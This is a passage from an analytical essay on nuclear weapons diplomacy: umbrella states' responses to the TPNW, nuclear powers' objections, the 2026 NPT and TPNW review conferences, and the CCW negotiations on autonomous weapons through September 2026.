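ICAN's *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2015) reports that a Norwegian state secretary, Bård Glad Pedersen, admitted on television that the United States, Norway's main ally, had formally asked Norway not to sign the Austrian Pledge. ICAN had an obvious interest in publicising this, but it was quoting a public broadcast. Norway abstained when the General Assembly set up the working group in 2015 and voted against negotiations in 2016. In a ministry press release, *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* (2016), Brende said that a ban before disarmament would be "empty posturing" and that Norway would not support proposals that weakened NATO.

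It is hard to tell from this how much the change of government mattered, because Russia annexed Crimea only five months later. Labour's return to power provides more evidence. In 2021 the party declared that signing the TPNW should be a goal for Norway and other NATO countries, according to ICAN. Støre, who had announced the Oslo conference, became prime minister that October. The advocacy site Progressive Hub reported that his coalition agreement made Norway the first NATO member to promise to attend the treaty's first meeting as an observer. In June 2022 Norway's main trade union confederation resolved to work for signature, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, but Norway still did not sign.

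The party in power therefore affected how far Norway would go towards a ban, but neither side would join one without Norway's allies. Støre had not faced that choice in 2012 because there was no treaty to sign. By 2018 there was one. Norway keeps other countries' nuclear weapons off its soil in peacetime as a voluntary policy, and the foreign ministry's review found that joining the treaty would make this a legal duty that also applied in war.

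### Sweden and the Netherlands

Sweden was not in NATO in 2017 and had a long record of supporting disarmament. It voted for the negotiations and for the treaty, and with Ireland it helped pay for an early UNIDIR study of the treaty's text (Afina, Borrie and colleagues, 2017). But Swedish newspapers reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned that signing could harm Sweden's military cooperation with the United States. The government asked a diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study the consequences of joining, and in January 2019 he advised against it. That July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being. Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

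Lundin also criticised the treaty's drafting, so defence ties were not the only reason. But Sweden had voted for the treaty with the same drafting. Its situation had changed because it now had to decide whether to accept legal duties, including a duty not to assist or encourage anyone's nuclear policy, while it was moving closer to a nuclear alliance.

In the Netherlands the argument reached the government through parliament. PAX, a Dutch peace group on ICAN's steering committee, helped organise a petition that gathered about 45,000 signatures, and in 2016 the lower house urged ministers to support talks on a ban. The government abstained in that October's vote on holding the talks, which every other NATO member opposed, and then sent a delegation to them in New York. It voted against the resulting treaty, saying it conflicted with the country's NATO obligations, had weak verification and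 might damage the NPT. Most analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs at the Dutch air base of Volkel, and the treaty would have required their removal.

The Dutch case suggests that public pressure can bring an umbrella state to the negotiations. It offers little evidence of persuasion during the negotiations, because the delegation arrived with a fixed position on NATO and did not change it.

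Austria and Ireland heard the same evidence as these three countries but belonged to no nuclear alliance, and they joined the treaty. Switzerland is neutral, read out the first joint statement in 2012 and voted for the treaty, but in 2018 its government decided not to sign for the time being. Swiss officials had advised that, in an extreme case of self-defence, the country would probably have to work with nuclear-armed states or their allies. Formal membership of an alliance may matter less than whether a government expects to need help from a nuclear-armed state in a crisis.

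## Why the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed out, 2012–2026

Nuclear-armed states had far more to give up than Norway or Switzerland, and they kept their distance from the humanitarian initiative from the start. Before the Oslo conference of March 2013, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT agreed to stay away, arguing that the meeting would draw attention away from practical, step-by-step disarmament. They did not attend the Nayarit conference either. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, attended the Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna conferences.

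The United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference in December 2014. The British delegate argued that an immediate ban would jeopardise the stability that nuclear weapons help to ensure, and the Americans also ruled out a ban. They risked little by attending, because the chair did not ask delegates to approve the summary. When diplomats began to design a treaty in 2016, both governments stayed away again.

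Ten days before the First Committee voted on opening negotiations, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper asking them to vote against the resolution rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks that followed. American officials wrote that the ban's supporters wanted to delegitimise deterrence. The officials worried that even if no nuclear-armed state joined, a ban could disrupt joint nuclear planning, the training of allied aircrews and visits by American ships and aircraft. All the allies except the Netherlands voted against the resolution.

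In that vote, on 27 October 2016, Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed negotiations, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour, seven weeks after its fifth nuclear test, and then skipped the talks. India said it wanted a full disarmament convention negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where it has a veto. The abstentions and North Korea's vote were therefore poor evidence of support for a ban. China and India both present themselves as supporters of disarmament, and abstaining probably let them avoid siding with Washington against a proposal that was popular in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

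When the negotiations opened in March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with British, French and other allied diplomats and asked whether anyone believed North Korea would agree to a ban. On 7 July, the day 122 states adopted the treaty, the American, British and French governments said they did not intend ever to join it. Russia and China had mostly left public criticism to others, but in October 2018 they signed a joint statement with the three Western powers. All five said the treaty would not bind them or help create customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation.

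### Deterrence as protection from suffering

In their 2017 statement, the United States, Britain and France credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. If they are right, a ban could cause the suffering its supporters want to prevent. Without nuclear weapons, the great powers might fight another conventional war on the scale of the Second World War, and the losing side might rebuild nuclear weapons during the fighting.

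Christopher Watterson (2026), writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists pairs of rivals that have avoided a major direct war, including the United States and China, and India and Pakistan. He thinks the treaty's advocates have to show that these successes were flukes, could not be repeated or had some cause other than nuclear weapons.

Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat, answered much of this in a report he coordinated for the treaty's members on security concerns. According to *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, the report argues that no one can prove or disprove that deterrence was the main reason there has been no large war since 1945. It also argues that deterrence will eventually fail because it depends on human psychology and on machines.

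History cannot settle this. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. The record is compatible with both estimates, although it counts against a risk as high as 3 per cent a year, which would have left only about an 8 per cent chance. Over the next fifty years, an annual risk of 1 per cent would mean about a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 0.1 per cent would mean about 5 per cent. Neither estimate accounts for how many people would have died in the conventional wars that deterrence may have prevented.

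The claim that deterrence must eventually fail is correct if the yearly risk of failure never falls towards zero. By the same reasoning, a world without nuclear weapons would eventually have a great conventional war. Governments are choosing between two risks that they cannot measure, and the humanitarian evidence covers only the consequences of nuclear war.

Supporters of the treaty have been more persuasive on a narrower point, that outsiders know little about how the nuclear-armed states take humanitarian consequences into account. Kmentt asks how nuclear planners count the harm to countries outside the war, how they apply the rule of proportionality to a target inside a city, and who would pay for the clean-up. The nuclear-armed states have not answered in any detail. Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network, who criticised the 2025 report, agreed with Kmentt that outsiders know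 little about this.

### The security environment

The three governments also complained in 2017 that the treaty's supporters had disregarded the realities of international security. Kmentt calls it disingenuous to make better security a condition for disarmament, because states can always point to some real or perceived imbalance to justify waiting. He also sees a double standard, since many countries without nuclear weapons are in regions at least as dangerous as those of NATO's members, and nobody accepts that as a reason for them to build a bomb.

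This is a good argument about fairness, but it offers an Estonian defence minister no alternative to rely on. Watterson similarly asks advocates to show that precision missiles and other conventional weapons could provide the same security, which he doubts.

This objection has grown stronger among European governments since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland and Sweden gave up military non-alignment to join NATO, a nuclear alliance. Supporters of the treaty draw the opposite lesson, because Russia used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. Defenders of deterrence reply that Russia invaded a country outside NATO but has not invaded a member. The two readings are compatible, because nuclear weapons may protect an aggressor as well as an alliance.

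### The NPT and the inspectors

The five powers have said that the TPNW contradicts the NPT and could undermine it. Kmentt finds this charge insulting to some of the TPNW's leading supporters, such as Ireland, which largely originated the NPT, and South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the NPT. He thinks the NPT suffers because the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to disarm. He also suggests that a government that keeps praising nuclear weapons as essential to its security is engaging in "proliferation" because it spreads the idea of having them. That is a very broad use of the word, but the underlying worry is reasonable.

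The record since 2017 supports Kmentt on the main point. No government has left the NPT for the ban treaty, and the last three NPT review conferences failed over other disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, Russia objected in 2022 to wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and the 2026 meeting broke down mainly over Iran. The ban may have made the two camps less willing to compromise, but it was not the deciding factor in any of these failures.

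Kmentt and the critics are both right about inspections because they compare the TPNW with different things. Most NPT members have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. Critics wanted the TPNW to make this protocol compulsory. The treaty requires members that already have the protocol to keep it but does not require other members to adopt it.

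Verifying that a state has eliminated its arsenal is much harder, and the treaty leaves that task to an authority chosen by its members. According to a UN transcript, Malaysia and New Zealand were still presenting a report from an informal working group on the subject in March 2025. Watterson thinks a disarmed world would need a near-perfect ability to detect cheating and the will to stop it, if necessary by force. Neither the treaty's supporters nor the nuclear-armed states have yet explained who would use force against a great power that was rebuilding its bombs, although the NPT also commits its members to the goal of disarmament.

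### A ban without the owners

The most common objection is that the treaty binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons. The three governments predicted in 2017 that it would not eliminate a single weapon. Kmentt calls this objection circular, since the treaty fails to remove weapons only because their owners refuse to join. He adds that a legal ban prepares the way for elimination, and cites the biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents.

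The bans on biological and chemical weapons are weaker precedents than he suggests. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, before governments negotiated the ban, and it agreed with the Soviet Union in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, before the chemical treaty was complete. In both cases, the countries with the largest stockpiles had already decided to disarm, or at least said they had. The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer precedent because its supporters also went ahead without the largest military powers.

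The strategy was designed to work without the nuclear-armed states. Its proponents expected them to refuse, and waiting for their consent would have produced nothing or a much weaker text. The treaty was supposed to affect them indirectly, through stigmatisation. Once nuclear weapons were illegal for most of the world, a bank might hesitate to finance their manufacturers, and an allied parliament might ask why its air force trained to drop them. Keeping the weapons would become more expensive and embarrassing, until some government decided that they were not worth it. The journalist Brett Wilkins reported that at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the treaty's members promised to keep "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons".

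Critics point out that this pressure would fall mostly on democracies. A British government has to face voters, journalists and pension-fund members in a way that the governments of Russia, China and North Korea do not. Kmentt replies that the treaty does not target any one state, and that progress on human rights and climate change also tends to begin in open societies, but he does not really deny the imbalance. If the strategy worked in Britain and France but not in Russia, many Europeans would feel less safe.

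### Signs of stigma

Opponents have sometimes behaved as though they expected the stigma to work. For example, the American paper of 2016 said a ban could obstruct military cooperation with countries that had not joined. In October 2020, when the treaty had nearly reached the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had joined and urged them to withdraw. This effort is hard to reconcile with the claim that the treaty would change nothing.

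The treaty has had some effect on investors. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in the world, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and internationally. PAX and ICAN counted 306 financial institutions backing these companies in a report of late 2022 and 260 in one of early 2025. But Norway's oil fund had excluded nuclear weapons makers more than a decade before the treaty existed, so some of this would have happened anyway. Losing some shareholders also does little to stop a missile programme, because the manufacturers' customers are governments with very large budgets.

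The evidence from umbrella states is mixed. Australia's Labor Party resolved in 2018 that it would sign the treaty in government, subject to conditions. It has governed since May 2022 and has not signed, although Australia soon stopped voting against the annual UN resolution calling on states to join. Watterson found that none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the 32 allies under their protection supported this resolution in December 2025, and that Australia's abstention was the most favourable vote among them.

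Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022, but none of them attended the third, in March 2025. The Arms Control Association reported that Japan also missed that meeting, despite strong domestic pressure to attend after Nihon Hidankyo, a group of atomic bomb survivors, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Akira Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them", 2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its long-standing policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory, so that American ones could enter. Kawasaki campaigns for ICAN and opposes the change. One would expect public horror at nuclear weapons to overcome fear of neighbouring states in Japan first, but it has not done so there.

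The best evidence for the stigma may be the November 2022 declaration by leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Five months earlier in Vienna, while Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". Six nuclear-armed states, including Russia, belong to the G20. Campaigners saw the declaration as a sign of their influence. But the other leaders may simply have wanted to restrain Russia, and India and China might have pressed for such wording without any treaty. None of the six changed its nuclear doctrine to match.

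In December 2026, Melissa Parke of ICAN said that the treaty's first review conference had had an impact on the nuclear powers, and that they knew test victims were a key issue for it (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Associated Press, in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France expanded its law on compensation for test victims during it. The timing is consistent with Parke's claim, but veterans and Polynesian islanders had pressed these two governments for decades. Compensation is also the part of the humanitarian agenda that a nuclear-armed state can most easily accept, because it concerns past explosions and requires no change to the present arsenal.

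### A turn to security arguments, 2023–2025

By 2023 the treaty's supporters had decided to challenge the nuclear-armed states on security as well. At the second meeting of the parties, in New York that year, Austria called nuclear deterrence "a high-risk gamble with the security of all humanity", according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The parties asked Austria to coordinate consultations on their own security concerns and to report in 2025.

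Avoiding the subject of deterrence had helped bring American allies to Oslo, but it had also let opponents present the treaty as the work of well-meaning people who did not understand security. That is fairly clearly the reason for this change. Kmentt now insisted that the TPNW "is a security treaty". He reasoned that a country that might starve because of other countries' nuclear war has a security problem that its own army cannot solve.

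The process resulted in Austria's *Report of the coordinator for the consultative process on security concerns* (2025), from which Kmentt highlighted three concerns. The first was that the effects of nuclear use would cross borders and multiply as the failure of one system caused others to fail. The second was that political tension, careless talk and new technology were raising the risk of a nuclear explosion. The third was that deterrence rests on the assumption that leaders and machines will behave predictably, which they may not.

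The instructions for the consultations called for both challenging the "nuclear deterrence paradigm" and engaging with sceptics of the treaty, two aims that were hard to reconcile. Kmentt (2025) listed both in *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons*, his slides for a March 2025 talk. The contributors he named were states that had joined or signed the treaty, their scientific advisers, the ICRC, ICAN and other experts, but no nuclear-armed or umbrella governments.

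Meier praised the report as a useful collection of findings, but he thought its language would discourage the governments it needed to reach. The report called deterrence "dangerous, misguided, unsustainable and unacceptable". He suggested starting with subjects on which both sides might act, such as transparency, reducing risks and help for victims. Kmentt and Meier agreed that the NPT's review process was the best place for a frank conversation, but that it would be hard to start one there.

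At their third meeting, which ended on 7 March 2025, the TPNW's parties still declared that deterrence rests on a risk "which threatens the survival of all", as Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work* reports. The treaty's supporters began with arguments about hospitals and were now making humanitarian, security and extinction arguments together.

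### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

In October 2024, Ireland and New Zealand tried a more modest approach, proposing that the UN appoint 21 independent experts to study what a nuclear war would do to people, societies and the environment. A government could support this without taking a position on the ban treaty or deterrence. The First Committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*.

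Only Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution creating a UN panel to study the effects of nuclear war. China voted in favour, and the other five nuclear-armed states abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* says that France and Britain reportedly lobbied NATO members to oppose the resolution and failed. Britain accepted the humanitarian premise but opposed further research into it. A Foreign Office spokesperson, quoted in BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*, said that nuclear war would be devastating for humanity and that "we don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that".

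The allies voted very differently on the panel than they do on the treaty. According to the UN General Assembly's official record, 12 of the 32 umbrella states supported the panel in the full Assembly's vote that December, 20 abstained and none opposed it. The 12 included Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, as well as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, where most analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs. A year later, none of the 32 voted to encourage states to join the ban. These governments do not object to evidence about suffering, or to more of it, as long as nobody asks them to give up their protection. A 2025 First Committee resolution to arrange a meeting on help for victims and contaminated land was even easier to support, and passed by 170 votes to 4 with 5 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

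The panel, which is due to report in 2027, has three working groups. They cover the physical effects of nuclear explosions, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the knock-on damage to economies, government and infrastructure. At a 2026 event described by VCDNP, Friess said the panel aimed to show that even a small nuclear conflict would have catastrophic effects worldwide. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that a few strikes on a battlefield or an empty area might do only limited harm, and Watterson has revived that argument. If the panel finds strong evidence against it, one of the main justifications for smaller nuclear weapons will look much weaker. But a scientific panel should not settle on its conclusion in advance, and sceptical governments may well quote Friess's remark.

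### The expiry of New START and the 2026 NPT conference

New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor. That November, the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, noted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) that no treaty limited the two countries' strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. The world still had more than 12,000 warheads, and he expected the number to grow. Objectors to the ban had long recommended gradual reductions agreed between the powers, so the expiry also damaged their case.

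The NPT's members met in New York from late April to 22 May. Their president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, each meant to satisfy more governments than the last. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that later drafts weakened or removed the first draft's criticism of growing and modernised arsenals, its references to no first use and to a successor to New START, and the principle that the NPT's permanence does not allow permanent possession of nuclear weapons. They also dropped references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

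The mention of the TPNW stayed in the fourth draft, and the American delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept that text. IPS, a news agency, noted that the draft was the first such document to refer to the humanitarian and environmental harm from nuclear tests. The humanitarian initiative had evidently changed what the nuclear-weapon states would accept in a text, though they would accept very little about what they should do next.

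The draft failed anyway, mainly over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the conference president, Viet, had removed criticism of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Viet did not put the draft forward. He had warned before the conference that the NPT could lose its credibility if the conference failed again. In an article hostile to American policy, InDepthNews quotes the US delegation's closing reminder that the NPT was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

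### The first review of the ban treaty

Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presided over the TPNW's first review conference, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 members, and 26 more states had signed but not ratified it. Another 46 countries came as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Australia was to send the deputy speaker of its lower house, according to one of Kawasaki's headlines.

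The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easy to reach because the nuclear-armed states were absent. In the declaration, the parties called deterrence a fallacy and described nuclear weapons as an "acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also referred to the existential threat these weapons pose to humanity, according to 洞口 (2026) in *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* ("Nuclear weapons threaten humanity"), a report for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The parties warned that using AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control.

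Kati Juva, a Finnish doctor, restated the medical case against nuclear weapons on behalf of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026). She said that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals, and that within two years of a nuclear war using a fraction of today's weapons, more than 95 per cent of Finns would lack adequate food. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2026.

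The decisions on victims showed what the treaty's members can and cannot do without the countries that caused the harm. They agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities damaged by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations offering help. They put off creating an international trust fund and set up a committee to work out how it would be run and financed. States outside the treaty carried out nearly all of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date, and few of its members are rich countries that could pay for the consequences. The next meeting of the parties will take place in New York in late 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

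Membership has grown slowly and mostly among countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up and no ally's weapons to rely on. The treaty passed the halfway mark among the world's states in 2025, when Kyrgyzstan joined. Ghana, which had signed in 2017, was completing its ratification (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). Both countries already belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones. In December 2025, 62 per cent of UN members, or about 120 countries, voted for the resolution urging states to join, compared with the 122 that had adopted the treaty in 2017. Over those eight years, the treaty's supporters persuaded many of those governments to accept legal duties under it, but the number of governments supporting it hardly grew.

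Some of the treaty's supporters are impatient for disarmament. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the review conference, Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing the norms against using, threatening and testing nuclear weapons, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. She asked delegates to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and begin new talks on reductions. The three governments could agree to both steps without joining the ban.

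## Autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2012–2026

While Norway was preparing the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, some of the groups behind the earlier bans turned their attention to weapons that hardly any army yet had. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. Five months later a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Many of its members had worked on landmines or cluster munitions, and they used the same method again.

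### Why established organisations hesitated

In 2009, before the campaign began, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with a physicist and two philosophers. For about three years, the leading disarmament groups took little interest in the cause. Carpenter, the political scientist who studied neglected causes, followed the case as it developed and wrote a chapter about it in *"Lost" Causes*.

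She found that these groups had practical reasons to hold back. The weapons had no victims yet. Sharkey and his colleagues were academics from outside the disarmament world, and the organisations best placed to help were still busy with cluster munitions. Their staff also worried that raising a subject associated with the *Terminator* films would make them look foolish to defence ministries, whose trust they had spent years earning.

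The groups changed their minds after Article 36, a small British organisation whose founders had worked on cluster munitions, took up the issue and Human Rights Watch followed. No injury had prompted the change. In much the same way, blinding lasers had not become an issue until the ICRC took up the subject.

Carpenter returned to science fiction in a 2016 article, for which she interviewed campaigners and attended their events. Critics had accused the campaign of exploiting fears that came from films. In her account, films gave diplomats and journalists a shared picture of the weapon, which saved a lot of explanation, but they also made the subject easy to laugh at, and campaigners worked to steer conversations back to law and existing technology. They still kept the name "killer robots", presumably because people remembered it. In a survey experiment that Carpenter and Kevin Young published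 in 2018, Americans who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed machines were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, though people who choose such films may differ from others in many ways. Reminding respondents of the films made little difference on average.

### Civilians, dignity, accountability and swarms

Campaigners had several arguments available, and better technology could defeat some of them but not others.

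The argument closest to those of the earlier campaigns is that autonomous weapons will kill civilians, because they cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool or judge whether an attack is worth the harm to bystanders. The strength of this argument depends on how well the machines perform. When the CCW parties first discussed the subject in 2014, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. In 2018 the United States submitted a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these weapons, such as more accurate strikes. Opponents of a ban could therefore also argue on humanitarian grounds, which defenders of landmines had found much harder to do.

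Evidence of harm to civilians is also hard for the campaign to use, because few of the many victims of drones can be shown to have been chosen by a machine. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that the UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. But people still control most of these drones, if only remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not in widespread use.

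The argument from dignity avoids this difficulty. Its supporters hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, because it cannot understand what it is doing. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that this was "not something that you can fix with better technology". The argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians. Sceptics reply that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and that a wounded soldier may care more about being hit than about who or what decided to fire. Supporters usually answer that a person aimed the shell and so made a moral decision, even if it was a bad one.

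A third worry is who would be held responsible for a war crime. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge. A commander who launched an autonomous weapon in good faith may have had neither when it attacked a clinic, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier. Hinds said that a machine cannot be held accountable but that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force. Governments that oppose new rules can accept the second point and conclude that the law has no gap. The accountability argument is therefore stronger as a case for keeping commanders in enough control to foresee what a weapon will do than as a case for a complete ban.

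In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented a short film in Geneva called *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones with explosive charges hunt down students and politicians. Russell called such weapons scalable. A remotely controlled drone needs an operator, which limits how many people an attacker can kill at once, but a few people could release a million autonomous drones. That would make them weapons of mass destruction that small groups could use. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write American policy on autonomy, replied that armies would develop defences, that governments had little reason to mass-produce such a weapon and that terrorists would struggle to build one in quantity.

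The fear that autonomous weapons will spread has proved more realistic than the film's most extreme scenes. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, told NPR in 2026 that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons, but not nuclear ones.

### What "humanity" meant in the debate

The argument about swarms comes closest to a catastrophe argument, but Russell was describing mass killing, not human extinction. Some of the most dramatic language came from outside the CCW. In April 2024 Austria held a conference in Vienna called *Humanity at the Crossroads*, which Kmentt, the diplomat behind the 2014 nuclear conference, helped organise. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". In 2026, according to the Associated Press, Pope Leo XIV and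 many advocacy groups presented the issue as existential, but the reason they gave for urgency was that the weapons might soon be too common to regulate easily.

When the November 2026 conference ended, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots (the campaign's present name), said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Her argument would be the same without the words "and humanity". The word is also ambiguous, because in the law of war "principles of humanity" means humane conduct, and *Losing Humanity* uses the word in roughly that sense. A reader who searches speeches on autonomous weapons for "humanity" will find it constantly and may overestimate how many speakers were worried about human survival.

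The Future of Life Institute is well known for warning that AI could end humanity, but its chair, Max Tegmark, did not mention extinction in the institute's response to the conference, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He wrote about dead civilians, "bad actors" and atrocities. The institute had made its other argument separately three days earlier, in a statement condemning the AI company Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

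Russia and the United States contested whether the existing law of war was already sufficient. They did not need to answer claims about humanity's future, and the published accounts of the conference do not describe them doing so. Løvold reports that by the fourth day, the draft suggested that any new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

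### How the campaign differed from its predecessors

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied the earlier campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions too closely. They compared how each campaign presented its issue, who took part and which institution it worked through.

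Autonomy is a behaviour, so it is harder to define and verify in a treaty than landmines, which are objects that inspectors can count in a warehouse. A drone that waits for an operator's order might choose its own targets after a software change, and nobody examining the wreckage could easily tell which it had done. Autonomy also promises an advantage in almost every kind of fighting. Many armies could do without mines and cluster munitions, and the major powers gave up nothing as widely useful when they banned blinding lasers.

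Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted campaigners to rely less on the claim that autonomous weapons would be indiscriminate, since engineers might fix that, and more on human dignity. They recommended asking for a duty to keep human control over the use of force rather than a ban on a category of weapon that nobody could define neatly. They also thought the CCW was unlikely to produce a binding treaty.

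Campaigners have since moved some way towards this position. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for both rules on "meaningful human control" and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But campaigners kept working mainly in the CCW, where events have so far gone much as Rosert and Sauer expected.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

The CCW parties took up the issue quickly by their own standards. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, they agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban at that meeting. After two more informal meetings, the 2016 review conference created the expert group, which first met in November 2017.

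In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the parties endorsed them that November. Governments affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. They also agreed to consider the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and declared the CCW an appropriate forum for the subject. The principles contained no prohibition, so Russia and the United States could accept them without changing any programme. Critics of a treaty could later cite them as proof that the existing law was working.

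At the 2021 review conference many governments wanted to start negotiating, but Russia and several others refused, and the parties agreed only to continue talking. Two years later they agreed on a stronger mandate for the expert group, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", by the end of 2026. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" kept both sides in the talks, because governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft of one, while those that wanted voluntary guidelines could treat them as guidelines.

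From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments. Under its two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because users could not anticipate or control their effects. They would regulate all others by requiring human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, for instance by limiting what kinds of targets a weapon could attack, and where and for how long it could operate.

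The upper tier added little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The obligations about control would have mattered more, because they would have required armies to design and use weapons in particular ways. Stop Killer Robots complained that the text did not address weapons aimed at people, and that a growing focus on compliance with existing law might obscure the importance of human control.

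Support for the text grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring arm, counts 46 states that, by the end of 2025, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By 4 September 2026 there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. A larger group of 130 states had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument.

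The balance of views among active speakers was rather different from these totals. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that made five or more contributions in March 2026, and eight of them did not support a binding instrument. Russia spoke most often. Under the consensus rule, delegations gain influence by proposing amendments and refusing those of others, so silent supporters had little influence.

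### The text of September 2026

In late August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC appealed to governments for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The expert group's last session was due to end on Friday 4 September. Nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defined the weapons, after talks in which critics accused leading states of stalling. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, dates the agreement to the Saturday.

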